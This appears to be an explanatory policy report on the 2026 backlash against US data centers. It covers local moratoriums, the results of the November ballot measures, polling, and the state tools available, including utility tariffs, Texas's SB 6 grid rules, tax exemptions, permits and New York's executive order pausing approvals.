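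*The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county* (The Texas Tribune, 2026) describes how Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, tried other means. Its commissioners twice voted down a moratorium after Senator Bettencourt, who also opposed the San Marcos ban, asked the attorney general to investigate counties that sought one. In March they instead cut the share of a property that buildings and parking lots may cover from 50 percent to 10 percent. A member of the citizen commission that helped write the rules admitted he wanted them strict enough "so none of them come". The commissioners also revoked their approval of an 862-acre campus after a local water utility refused to supply it. The developer sued, and another company sued over delays to its projects. Strict rules therefore don't protect a county from lawsuits if a court could decide that the county had no power to make them.

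Counties in this position can still refuse a property tax break. The Hood County judge told his colleagues that negotiating one might be the only leverage they would ever have. The problem is growing. The Texas Tribune found that almost half of the data centers planned in Texas would be outside city limits, compared with 12 percent of existing ones.

### Local action since the election

Towns and cities elsewhere have continued to pause data center development since the November 3 election. Northampton's council unanimously approved a one-year moratorium on November 5 (Cammalleri, 2026, *Northampton City Council unanimously approves yearlong moratorium on AI data centers*). Edmond extended its pause on November 9, and Boise adopted a new one the next day. In mid-November, San Jose enacted a temporary ban while it writes standards (Menconi, 2026, *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*).

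Some of these are large cities. Shortly before the election, the Milwaukee and San Diego councils unanimously passed moratoriums, according to Jannene's *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium* (2026) and KPBS's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). The Memphis council passed a 135-day pause by 7–5 after a longer moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie in October, and members were still discussing permanent rules on November 9.

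The four cities in Greenwood's article had adopted only temporary measures, although its headline refers to cities moving to "ban" data centers. Two of them were continuing work they had begun before the election. Officials in Amherst, Massachusetts, put off a decision on a ban or moratorium until 2027 and will resume their hearing on January 6 (Merzbach, 2026, *Amherst officials delay decisions on data center ban or moratorium until 2027*). Local governments have continued to act since the election, but the newest national count predates it, so it's unclear whether they have sped up or slowed down.

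Boise's mayor, Lauren McLean, said she used the city's power because Idaho had not acted: "in the absence of a statewide moratorium, I'm pulling the emergency brake". She would apparently have welcomed state action.

In western Massachusetts, towns and the state are acting together. The region is an unlikely place for hyperscale data centers, since land is expensive and commercial electricity in the state costs 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, against a national average of 15. Even so, Holyoke and Shutesbury have banned data centers, and Greenfield, Easthampton and Westfield have paused them. On December 4, *Bracing for the data center boom* (Klein, 2026) reported that towns and the legislature were scrambling to draft rules. Governor Maura Healey had already strengthened the towns' position in September by requiring developers to get local approval before moving on to state permits, according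 to *Healey order subjects proposed data centers to local approvals* (Greenfield Recorder, 2026).

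## What did voters decide in November 2026?

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and supporters of restrictions won 40. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 in favor of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). On the same day, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took at least five governorships from Republicans, many of them after campaigning against data centers. The local measures are much better evidence of what people think about data centers, because someone choosing a governor also weighs many other issues.

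### The ballot measures

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Voters approved five full bans and twelve partial ones. Several of the partial bans in Ohio apply only to data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Maine voters passed three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, so officials can ignore the results.

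In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for a $6 billion data center. Residents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a referendum and filed 1,529 (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). The November ballot had a separate question for each of the four parcels, and a yes vote would have kept the rezoning. About 80 percent voted no on each question, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026).

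Grove City, Ohio, passed Issue 28 with only 55 percent of the vote. As Bonatesta describes it, the measure requires voters to approve any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or need more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Sprigg Township, also in Ohio, a developer planned a data center at an old power plant, and the township could get a say only by adopting zoning. Voters approved zoning with 53 percent of 627 ballots.

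Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Voters there rejected, by 325 to 105, a charter amendment that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve a large project. The amendment would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center for which the city had already rezoned 320 acres. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the amendment but also objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). His objection is reasonable, because the amendment covered large developments in general, and a voter could dislike the extra procedure without wanting another data center.

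Lundry, who built a results tracker for the election, counted 47 measures, and the side favoring restriction won 46 of them. This total is higher than Bonatesta's, and much of the difference appears to come from Maine, where Lundry lists seven moratoriums.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question on allowing data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
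| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| General rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Bond from developers who seek a tax break | 1 | 87% |

Lundry concludes that people vote no most firmly when they can picture the data center. That may be right, but the towns that voted on a specific project were also the ones where opponents had already gone door to door for signatures, and each average covers only a few places.

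The total has the same problem. Most towns have never held such a vote, and those that did tended to have a proposal nearby or organized opposition. Lundry's 47 measures drew roughly 260,000 votes, some from the same people voting on several measures, while more than 100 million people vote in a US midterm. Still, voters had also backed limits in all six local measures earlier in 2026. In April, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, favored requiring voter approval for certain tax districts over $10 million, which cities also use for data centers, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Monterey Park, California, later passed a permanent ban with more than 86 percent of the vote, according to Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*. Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote on two more measures in December, and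 Mandan, North Dakota, on one.

These results don't fit well with the claim that towns are losing the decision to states, because the authority that town councils lost on November 3 went to their own residents. Wilmington's voters overruled their council, and voters in Ashville, Ohio, threw out the terms their village had set for negotiations with the data center company EdgeConneX. Janesville, Wisconsin, and Grove City made some future projects subject to a public vote.

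### The positions of the winning candidates

The most cited count of the winners' positions comes from *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. Data Center Watch staff looked up candidates' publicly documented positions and used preliminary results from November 4 to sort the winners by the most restrictive policy each supported.

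| Position | Governors | Members of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or moratorium | 12 | 61 |
| Regulation or conditional development | 20 | 246 |
| Only a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act | – | 68 |
| Support for development, with no restriction | – | 3 |
| No classified position | 2 | 15 |
| Total | 34 | 393 |

The first row is fairly informative, though it too combines different positions, since some members of Congress in it want a national moratorium and others want only a local or state one. Most of the people in it are Democrats. By the project's percentages, 11 of the 22 Democratic governors in the count support a ban or moratorium, compared with one of the 12 Republicans, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, who has proposed a temporary pause.

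The second row, "conditional development," is much looser. It can describe a politician who wants as many data centers as possible provided that they pay for their own power lines, and also one whose conditions few developers could meet. Only three of the 393 members of Congress were classified as plain supporters of development, which suggests that almost any condition was enough to move a supporter out of that row. OpenAI might also qualify as a conditional supporter, since two days after the election it asked policymakers to write "clear rules for how the industry builds," according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

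The 68 members in the third row show that a vote can reveal little about a member's position. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which failed to pass, was meant to keep households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers need. Its sponsor was Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, ran ads calling him "the face of data centers." Data Center Watch sensibly left those 68 members out of its headline figure of 78 percent of Congress in favor of regulation or restrictions. But most of the 78 percent are members in the second row, so the figure doesn't show that a majority of Congress supports any particular rule.

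### Opinion polls

In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data center in their own community. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton et al., 2026) dates the poll to March and says 70 percent disapproved of data centers, a broader claim than Gallup's question supports.

In a New Jersey poll by Stockton University, voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. Many people apparently accept that data centers have to go somewhere, so every town that votes can ban them even if most voters don't support a national ban. A temporary ban may be easier to support: in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction, Trapnell reports.

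Opposition also grew during the campaign, from 49 percent in an Annenberg poll early in the year to 61 percent in the summer, according to Desjardins and Anderson's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. In August, a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey of 1,000 adults found 65 percent opposed to a data center in their community. By Election Day, NBC's and CBS's exit polls both put local opposition at 76 percent. The AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), found about three-quarters opposed. Some of the increase after August may reflect a difference in respondents, because exit polls cover voters and the August survey covered all adults.

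In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity costs.

How much the issue mattered to people's votes is harder to measure, because the answer changes with the question:

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers as a factor in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers as a factor in the vote | About 25% crucial |
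| TrueDot.ai, 1,952 registered voters | Most important issue in the vote | 3% data centers |
| Cygnal, a Republican firm | What drove the vote | 1% AI |

As Lundry reports it, NBC's poll item covered AI as well as data centers, so the 56 percent of voters who called it a crucial or major issue could include people who feared losing a job to AI. That figure is usually quoted as proof of a data center election, but more voters in the same poll gave that rating to government corruption (90 percent), the cost of living (89 percent), the war in Iran (74 percent) and immigration enforcement (73 percent).

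In a poll paid for by OpenAI, TrueDot tested the effect of wording. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and 33 percent said yes. OpenAI has an interest in the lower number, but because the split was random, the wording very likely caused the 24-point gap. NBC's question is similar to the first version because it asks how important the issue was, so its 56 percent is probably somewhat high too.

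Polls that ask voters for a single top issue can understate concern about data centers. Someone angry about a $200 electricity bill may well choose the cost of living, even if they blame a data center for the bill. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes this argument about an October NBC poll in which 3 percent named data centers as the country's most important issue. The argument is plausible, but it also means that these polls can't show how much of the anger about prices was about data centers.

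### Did data centers decide any races?

Newsweek has the most direct evidence that they did. It had scored every sitting member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. It concluded that lawmakers with the strongest pro-AI records were the most likely to lose.

We can't conclude that without knowing how many of the Republicans who won were also boosters, which Newsweek's article doesn't report. If half of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include at least 13 boosters less than once in 200 tries, and the finding would be striking. If 80 percent were boosters, it would happen about 40 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure may be closer to the truth, since Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats averaged 1.97.

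Even a real difference could have another cause. Members who lose tend to hold competitive seats, such as Gabe Evans's in Colorado and Thomas Kean Jr.'s in New Jersey, so a fair comparison would match boosters with skeptics of the same party in similar districts. The Senate figure is weaker still. Newsweek reports that "two of the five" defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent," had booster scores. Two of five is 40 percent. Reaching 60 percent requires counting Darlene Graham of South Carolina, whom the article singles out for her AI industry donations, not her score.

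Advertising data point the other way. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by over three to one, ABC News reports. Yet Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to an analysis that Reason cites. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers by November, leaving Democrats little to contrast themselves with. Alternatively, Democrats may have used the ads most where they expected a hard race. Neither comparison, then, shows much about how the issue affected votes.

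The governors' races are hard to interpret for the same reason. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* described candidates of both parties hurrying in August to distance themselves from data centers. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had both courted the industry and then turned more skeptical. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. In Wisconsin, the Republican Tom Tiffany ran ads against "data center David Crowley" but lost to Crowley, who eventually came out for a moratorium. In these three races, party predicted the winner better than the candidate's record on data centers did. Ayotte is a possible counterexample, since she is a Republican who backed a pause and won while Democrats took both chambers of her state's legislature, but she was also the sitting governor.

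Many people who opposed data centers still voted Republican. In CBS's exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans who were opposed stayed with their party, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Democrats were more likely to be opposed, so opponents would have leaned Democratic even if the issue had changed no votes. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), by the Massachusetts researchers, argues that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt them. Their survey shows that the industry was unpopular but can't show that this changed votes.

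The scale of the Democratic victory also makes a single cause unlikely. By November 5, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats, and Republicans had made no net gain in any chamber. In *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, Garofalo (2026) is sympathetic to the revolt but lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of a president's party as other reasons to have expected a Democratic win. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) polled 3,000 midterm voters for *The Receipts* and found that the cost of living was their main motive, though healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war also played a part.

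Democrats had a 21-point lead on data centers among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll published by Climate Power, an advocacy group (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). But *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit poll preferred Democrats on almost every issue, so the lead doesn't set data centers apart. The lead may also have been recent, since *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found in September that many Americans trusted neither party to handle AI and data centers.

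The best case for a decisive effect is probably Ohio's Senate race, where Brown spent millions on ads about data centers and beat Husted by about five points. For the issue to have decided the race, about 2.5 percent of voters would have to have chosen Brown over Husted because of it. If 3 percent of Ohio voters cared most about data centers, as in TrueDot's national poll, nearly all of them would have to be people who would otherwise have chosen Husted. That is unlikely, but data centers may have mattered more in Ohio than nationally, and they could also have swayed voters who ranked them second or third. Comparing how far similar counties swung, with and without a proposed data center, would provide better evidence than any of the exit polls.

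Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centers was critical to his victory. Candidates aren't reliable judges of why they won, but a politician who believes a promise won the election has a strong reason to keep it. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, said the industry should expect those who promised moratoriums "to want to deliver."

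## Which powers do states have that towns lack?

A governor or legislator who wants to keep such a promise has more powers to use than a mayor. A town's main power is over land within its borders. A state also regulates electric utilities, writes most of the tax code, issues environmental permits and can make companies publish figures they would rather keep private. It can do all of this without declaring a moratorium, and most of these powers affect what a data center costs or who pays for it, not whether the developer can build it.

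### Large-load tariffs

A utility that agrees to serve a 500-megawatt data center builds lines and substations for 500 megawatts. If the data center uses much less, or its owner goes bankrupt, the utility still has to recover the cost from somebody. A large-load tariff is a set of rates and contract terms that puts more of this risk on very large customers. The utility usually drafts it, and the state utility commission approves, amends or rejects it.

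In one of the best-known examples, Ohio's utility commission adopted a settlement in July 2025 between AEP Ohio (the utility that serves Columbus), the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff*, 2025). The resulting tariff covers new data centers and expansions of 25 megawatts or more.

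Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a customer contracts for a number of megawatts and has up to four years to build up to that amount. The contract then runs for another eight years. AEP Ohio bills for a minimum share of the contracted capacity, even if the customer uses less. The minimum is 64 percent for a 30-megawatt site and rises with size to a maximum of 85 percent at about 117 megawatts.

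Suppose a company contracts for 500 megawatts but uses only 300 after the build-up period. AEP Ohio bills it for 425, the new minimum. Suppose also that the equipment costs $60 million a year, which the utility would recover in full by charging $10 a month for each of the 500,000 kilowatts under contract. The real charges are more complicated. The table compares the new minimum with no minimum and with the 65 percent minimum that, according to the law firm Vorys, AEP Ohio's earlier tariff required.

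| Minimum charge | Megawatts billed | Data center pays per year | Left for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | $36 million | $24 million |
| 65% of contract | 325 | $39 million | $21 million |
| 85% of contract | 425 | $51 million | $9 million |

The new rule therefore cuts the cost to other customers by more than half, but they still pay for 75 of the 200 unused megawatts unless AEP Ohio can find another customer for the equipment.

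The tariff also requires collateral in case the customer disappears before paying the minimum charges. On the same assumptions, those charges come to about $553 million over a 12-year contract. The customer has to guarantee half of that, about $277 million, unless it has both a high credit rating and more than ten times that amount in cash. Google would presumably be exempt, but a company formed last year to build a single campus would not.

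Leaving early is expensive too. A customer that took four years to build up its demand can't pay to end its contract until the end of year nine, and the exit fee is 36 months of minimum charges, or $153 million. Only three years of the contract remain then, so leaving costs about as much as staying and using no power. Under a separate agreement for the construction period, a customer that cancels the project or delays it by more than a year must reimburse AEP Ohio for everything the utility spent on building the connection.

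Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement. Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) argues that the companies' alternative would have shifted more costs onto households, though the Consumers' Counsel was hardly neutral, having signed the settlement. The companies objected to being treated differently from a steel mill of the same size. In a passage quoted by EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, the commission replied that data centers carry "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers don't. This seems right, because many data centers would cut back at once if demand for AI fell, whereas a steel mill and a car plant are less likely to fail in the same year.

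The tariff also appears to have discouraged speculative requests. Requests to AEP Ohio for data center load fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000 after developers had to pay for studies and commit to contracts like these.

The AEP Ohio settlement's main limitation is that it covers wires and not power plants. AEP Ohio doesn't generate the electricity it delivers, and the settlement, as Power Magazine quotes it, focuses on "the retail impacts of major transmission investment". Ohio households still pay the higher capacity prices that data centers cause across the PJM region. Virginia's commission could go further because Dominion Energy owns power plants. Dominion had proposed 14-year contracts for customers of 25 megawatts or more. In November 2025 the commission approved a version with minimums of 85 percent for wires and 60 percent for generation, starting in 2027.

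### Interconnection rules

A developer that wants one 500-megawatt data center may ask five utilities for power and build wherever it first gets a good offer. Planners who add up the requests count 2,500 megawatts of demand and may build to meet it. A state can change interconnection rules to make duplicate requests more expensive and easier to detect.

Texas set conditions for connecting large electricity customers to the grid in Senate Bill 6, which the legislature passed in May 2025 and Governor Abbott signed on June 20, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). The law covers customers that request more than 75 megawatts at a single site, although the state's utility commission may lower that threshold, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. Such a customer must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study of the connection's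 effect on the transmission grid and show that it owns, leases or otherwise controls the site. If it later requests more capacity, it pays another fee, and any money left over from the first study counts toward its later bills for the same site, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of a late version of the bill.

The customer must also tell the utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The House version let customers withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details. Even so, a utility that knows about the other request can wait to order a transformer.

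Senate Bill 6 also changes what happens when power runs short. ERCOT first uses the services it buys on the market, including voluntary cutbacks by paid customers. If that isn't enough, it may order data centers to start their backup generators or use less power, provided those generators can cover at least half of their demand, according to Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas*. Large sites that connect after December 31, 2025 also need equipment that lets the utility disconnect them once ERCOT has begun ordering blackouts. Otherwise, a utility might cut off a neighborhood while a nearby data center kept running.

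The fee is too small to deter a serious speculator. RCM Hill, the company that sued Hill County, had agreed to pay roughly $100,000 an acre for its land, so the minimum study fee would have been about the price of one acre. The disclosure rule covers only requests within the state, so a developer doesn't have to disclose an identical request in Oklahoma. The emergency rule eases some of the strain on the grid but adds to air pollution, since many of the generators that ERCOT can call on burn diesel.

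None of this lets Texas refuse a data center on the grounds that the state already has too many. A developer that controls its site, pays the fees and waits for the necessary power lines can still connect to the grid.

### Sales tax exemptions

A company that buys $5 billion of servers in a state with a 6 percent sales tax would owe $300 million in tax. Most states waive this tax for data centers, on the first servers and on their replacements. A state can raise the cost of building there by ending the exemption.

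The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy, a research group, counts 38 states with economic incentives for data centers and 28 that are considering eliminating them, according to *Five Steps Local Communities Can Take To Deal With Data Centers* (Fulton, 2026). The second number probably overstates how many states are considering repeal. The National Conference of State Legislatures also counted 38 and 28 in April, but its 28 states had bills to "scale back or modify" incentives. It found at least nine that had considered repeal, according to *States Reconsider Data Center Tax Incentives* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

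Under Virginia's sales tax exemption, data center operators reported about $33.2 billion of eligible equipment and software in the 2025 fiscal year, which saved them roughly $1.9 billion in tax, according to Virginia Business. About $1.6 billion of this would have gone to the state, and presumably most of the rest to local and regional governments. The AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* objects that when a legislature waives the local part of the sales tax along with the state's, a town loses revenue without having had a vote.

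Virginia's senate proposed ending the exemption in January 2027, eight years early. The state instead kept it and began taxing the electricity that data centers use, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, from July 2026 to June 2028. The tax can raise at most $600 million a year, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). That is less than a third of what the exemption costs. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) describes the compromise as essentially what industry lobbyists had asked for.

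Other states went further in 2026, though mostly with partial repeals or pauses. The table draws on Leddy (2026) in *Multistate Monitor* and, for Arizona, on Priest (2026), *Data centers dominated 2026 session*.

| State | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Legislature | Data centers that open from August 1, 2026 lose certain incentives, including an exemption from tax on business equipment |
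| Washington | Legislature | Ended the exemption for urban data centers that qualify by refurbishing, from July 1, 2026 |
| Nebraska | Legislature, then governor | Repealed an exemption for equipment made in the state for data centers elsewhere; the governor then closed off a second program |
| Arizona | Legislature, in the budget | Froze the sales tax exemption through 2029 |
| Illinois | Governor | Paused new incentive agreements from July 1, 2026 |
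| Ohio | Governor | Paused exemptions for new projects |
| Massachusetts | Governor | Held off on accepting applications |

Washington Governor Bob Ferguson also wants to end the state's remaining exemption for new data centers, which his office expects to raise more than $25 million a year, but the legislature has yet to vote on it (Robinson (2026), in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*). In Pennsylvania, both chambers passed repeal language in June, but no repeal reached the governor, according to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026).

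A freeze on tax breaks can fail if companies have time to apply before it starts. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, wanted to abolish the state's data center tax exemption, calling it a "corporate handout," Fortune (2026) reported in March. The legislature settled on a pause, and companies filed more than 100 applications in the two weeks before it took effect, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Arizona's Data Center Tax Break Moratorium Draws 107 Applications in Two Weeks* (2026). Many of these projects may never go ahead, but the state could be giving up revenue on the rest for years.

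Some economists would keep the exemptions. Michel (2026), in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a generally available exemption for business inputs isn't a subsidy and makes the tax system more neutral. The usual reasoning is that a tax on a company's equipment gets built into its prices, and customers then pay sales tax on top of it. This is a good argument for exempting all business equipment, but a weaker one for a program like Virginia's. That program requires $150 million of investment and at least 50 new jobs, so a dentist who buys one server pays the tax and Amazon doesn't.

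Repeal in one state also doesn't apply in others. Kentucky created an exemption in 2024 and expanded it in 2025. Mark Sommer, a tax attorney whom Leddy interviewed, says dozens of data centers are now coming. Most Kentucky counties levy a 3 percent tax on energy sales for their schools, and Sommer calculates that a 650-megawatt site could more than double funding per student in one of the state's smallest districts. But a state with generous incentives can withdraw them quickly. The University of Kansas' *Chaos in the early days of data center policies* reports that researchers who collected policies from all 50 states until early 2026 named Nebraska as a high-incentive state. By July, Nebraska's governor had ended access to one of its main programs.

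### Environmental permits

An environment agency can refuse a permit only for reasons that the law governing the permit allows. For an air permit, these mostly concern emissions. The agency checks how much the site could emit, whether its equipment meets the required standard and whether its exhaust would push local air pollution above a federal health limit. If the site meets these requirements, the applicant is generally entitled to the permit, even if electricity bills will rise or most residents oppose the project. A court can overturn a refusal based on those objections.

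The agency reviews a site more closely if it could emit more pollution. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a data center with diesel backup generators normally needs a major-source permit if it could emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year. To get that permit, the developer must use the best available pollution controls and model the effect on nearby air. Federal standards allow a new large diesel generator to emit about 6.4 grams of pollution, mostly nitrogen oxides, per kilowatt-hour. The two hundred generators at a 500-megawatt site could therefore emit about 3.5 tons an hour and pass the threshold after about 70 hours at full load. Developers usually avoid needing a major-source permit by accepting one that caps the generators' running hours, which limits the pollution but doesn't stop the project.

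Agencies have more discretion where the air already violates a federal standard. The threshold for counting as a major source is lower there, and the developer of a major source has to offset its emissions by securing cuts elsewhere. An analysis of other sites, sizes and methods must also show that the project's benefits significantly outweigh its environmental and social costs, which is the closest federal air law comes to a test of whether a data center should be built.

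Stormwater permits give a state agency less control over a project. Most builders who disturb an acre or more of land register under a general permit that the state has already written. They file a notice and prepare a plan to control erosion, and staff don't normally judge each site on its merits. The agency can require an individual permit in some cases, but only for reasons related to runoff.

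Power over water supply varies widely by state. New Mexico's state engineer can refuse a new well that would impair existing water rights, conflict with conservation or harm the public welfare, which is a broad term. In Texas, landowners own the groundwater under their land, and local districts, where they exist, regulate pumping.

A state legislature can give its agencies more grounds for refusing permits, as New York did in its 2019 climate law. Under that law, the state's environment department refused in June 2022 to renew the air permit for Greenidge, a gas-fired power plant in the Finger Lakes that runs a bitcoin mine on the same site, because the plant's emissions conflicted with the law's climate targets. Greenidge appealed and kept operating. In November 2024 a state judge agreed that the department could refuse a permit on climate grounds but annulled the refusal, finding that the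 department hadn't properly considered whether the plant was justified despite the conflict. The two sides settled a year later, and Greenidge received a new permit with tighter emissions limits.

The state had a statute that explicitly covered its reason for refusing, yet after more than three years the plant was cleaner but still open. A refusal would be harder to defend in a state without such a law. An agency can delay a decision more easily than it can refuse a permit, but it can't delay indefinitely. The Clean Air Act gives it one year to decide on a complete application for the kind of major-source permit described above, and an applicant can ask a court to order a decision.

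### Reporting duties and nondisclosure agreements

Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before disclosing who is building or how much water the site needs. A council can refuse, but the developer may then go to a county that agrees. A statewide ban on these agreements removes that option within the state.

Ferguson's proposal in Washington would bar state and local agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers and require operators to publish their water and energy use. A New Jersey bill would instead prohibit the data centers themselves from using such agreements to hide their development plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks*. Much of the secrecy is in private deals, so a ban that covers only public agencies would still let a developer buy up farmland through a shell company and require each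 seller to keep quiet.

Earlier disclosure would mainly help towns bargain. *New Data Centers Report Provides Guidance on Navigating AI Boom* (McGeehan, 2026) describes a Lincoln Institute framework for communities to settle their priorities before they negotiate with a data center company. A council can't easily settle priorities with its residents if it has promised not to tell them about the project. Residents of The Dalles, for example, learned how much water Google used only after a court fight.

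Many existing reporting duties are attached to tax breaks. Virginia can estimate what its exemption costs because operators have to report what they buy. Pennsylvania can't say precisely what Amazon's claims cost, because in 2021 the state replaced a refund that companies had to apply for with a waiver that nobody tracks. By one earlier count, 12 of 32 states with data center tax breaks didn't even disclose the total revenue they lost.

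Figures that companies report themselves also need checking. In Texas, 138 data centers had qualified for the sales tax exemption by July 2026, but the state had audited only 20 and found six out of compliance, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*. At that rate, about 40 of the 138 would be out of compliance, although auditors may have started with the most suspicious cases. Companies can also claim that their water or electricity use is a trade secret, and most public records laws protect trade secrets in some form. A disclosure law would have to make these figures explicitly public.

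### Projects that already have approval

A developer with a vested application can usually ignore a town's new zoning rule. States have more power over approved projects, but mostly to require payments or reports rather than to stop the projects.

Virginia's electricity tax applies to data centers that have been running for years. A 500-megawatt site running at 80 percent of capacity would owe about $39 million a year, or less if the statewide cap takes effect. Washington's change affects existing sites when they refurbish. Maine's law does not apply to data centers that opened before August, and a pause on new agreements, like the one in Illinois, leaves existing agreements in place. Illinois grants its exemptions for up to 20 years, in renewable five-year terms. A state that cancels a signed agreement early may face a claim for breach of contract.

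AEP Ohio's tariff exempts data centers that already had service or a contract when it took effect, unless they expand by 25 megawatts or more. The company warns that a pending rate case could change this. Customers generally have no right to keep their original rate, so a commission can extend minimum charges to older sites if it can justify the change. Law360 reports that Senate Bill 6's standards apply to interconnection agreements in effect on or after June 20, 2025. Taken literally, that includes agreements developers signed before that date. But only sites that connect after 2025 must have the equipment for disconnecting them in an emergency.

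Environmental permits can lapse. A federal major-source permit generally expires if construction doesn't start within 18 months, so a developer still waiting for a grid connection may have to apply again under the rules in force at that time. Major sources also need an operating permit that they must renew every five years, and New York used this renewal requirement to challenge a plant that was already running. A data center whose generator hours are capped may never need an operating permit, in which case the agency has few chances to reopen its decision unless the site expands or exceeds its limits.

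## Which states have paused new data centers, and by what authority?

By early December 2026, three states had paused approvals for new data centers. In all three cases the governor acted without a new law, first Kathy Hochul of New York in July, then Greg Abbott of Texas and Tina Kotek of Oregon. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed one in June, but Hochul had still not signed it in December.

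### New York's executive order

Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14. It directs New York's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside permit applications for building or expanding any data center that uses, or could use, at least 50 megawatts. Facilities on the same site or adjoining sites count as one, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). So a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting a 90-megawatt campus in half across two adjoining sites.

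The order stops only discretionary approvals, in which the department's staff judge each application. A builder can still register under an existing general permit, as most do for stormwater. Local governments can still vote on zoning and issue building permits and other local approvals. Some projects can therefore go ahead, but probably not the largest, because a 500-megawatt site with two hundred diesel generators would very likely need a discretionary air permit.

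The order exempts data centers under 50 megawatts, those used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and Empire AI, the state's academic computing consortium. In Orangetown, north of New York City, the company DataBank wants to add 15 megawatts to a data center that would still be under 50 megawatts afterward. Its lawyer told RCBizJournal that the order doesn't apply. But after months of public protest, the town's planning board had just voted unanimously to require a deeper environmental review of the expansion.

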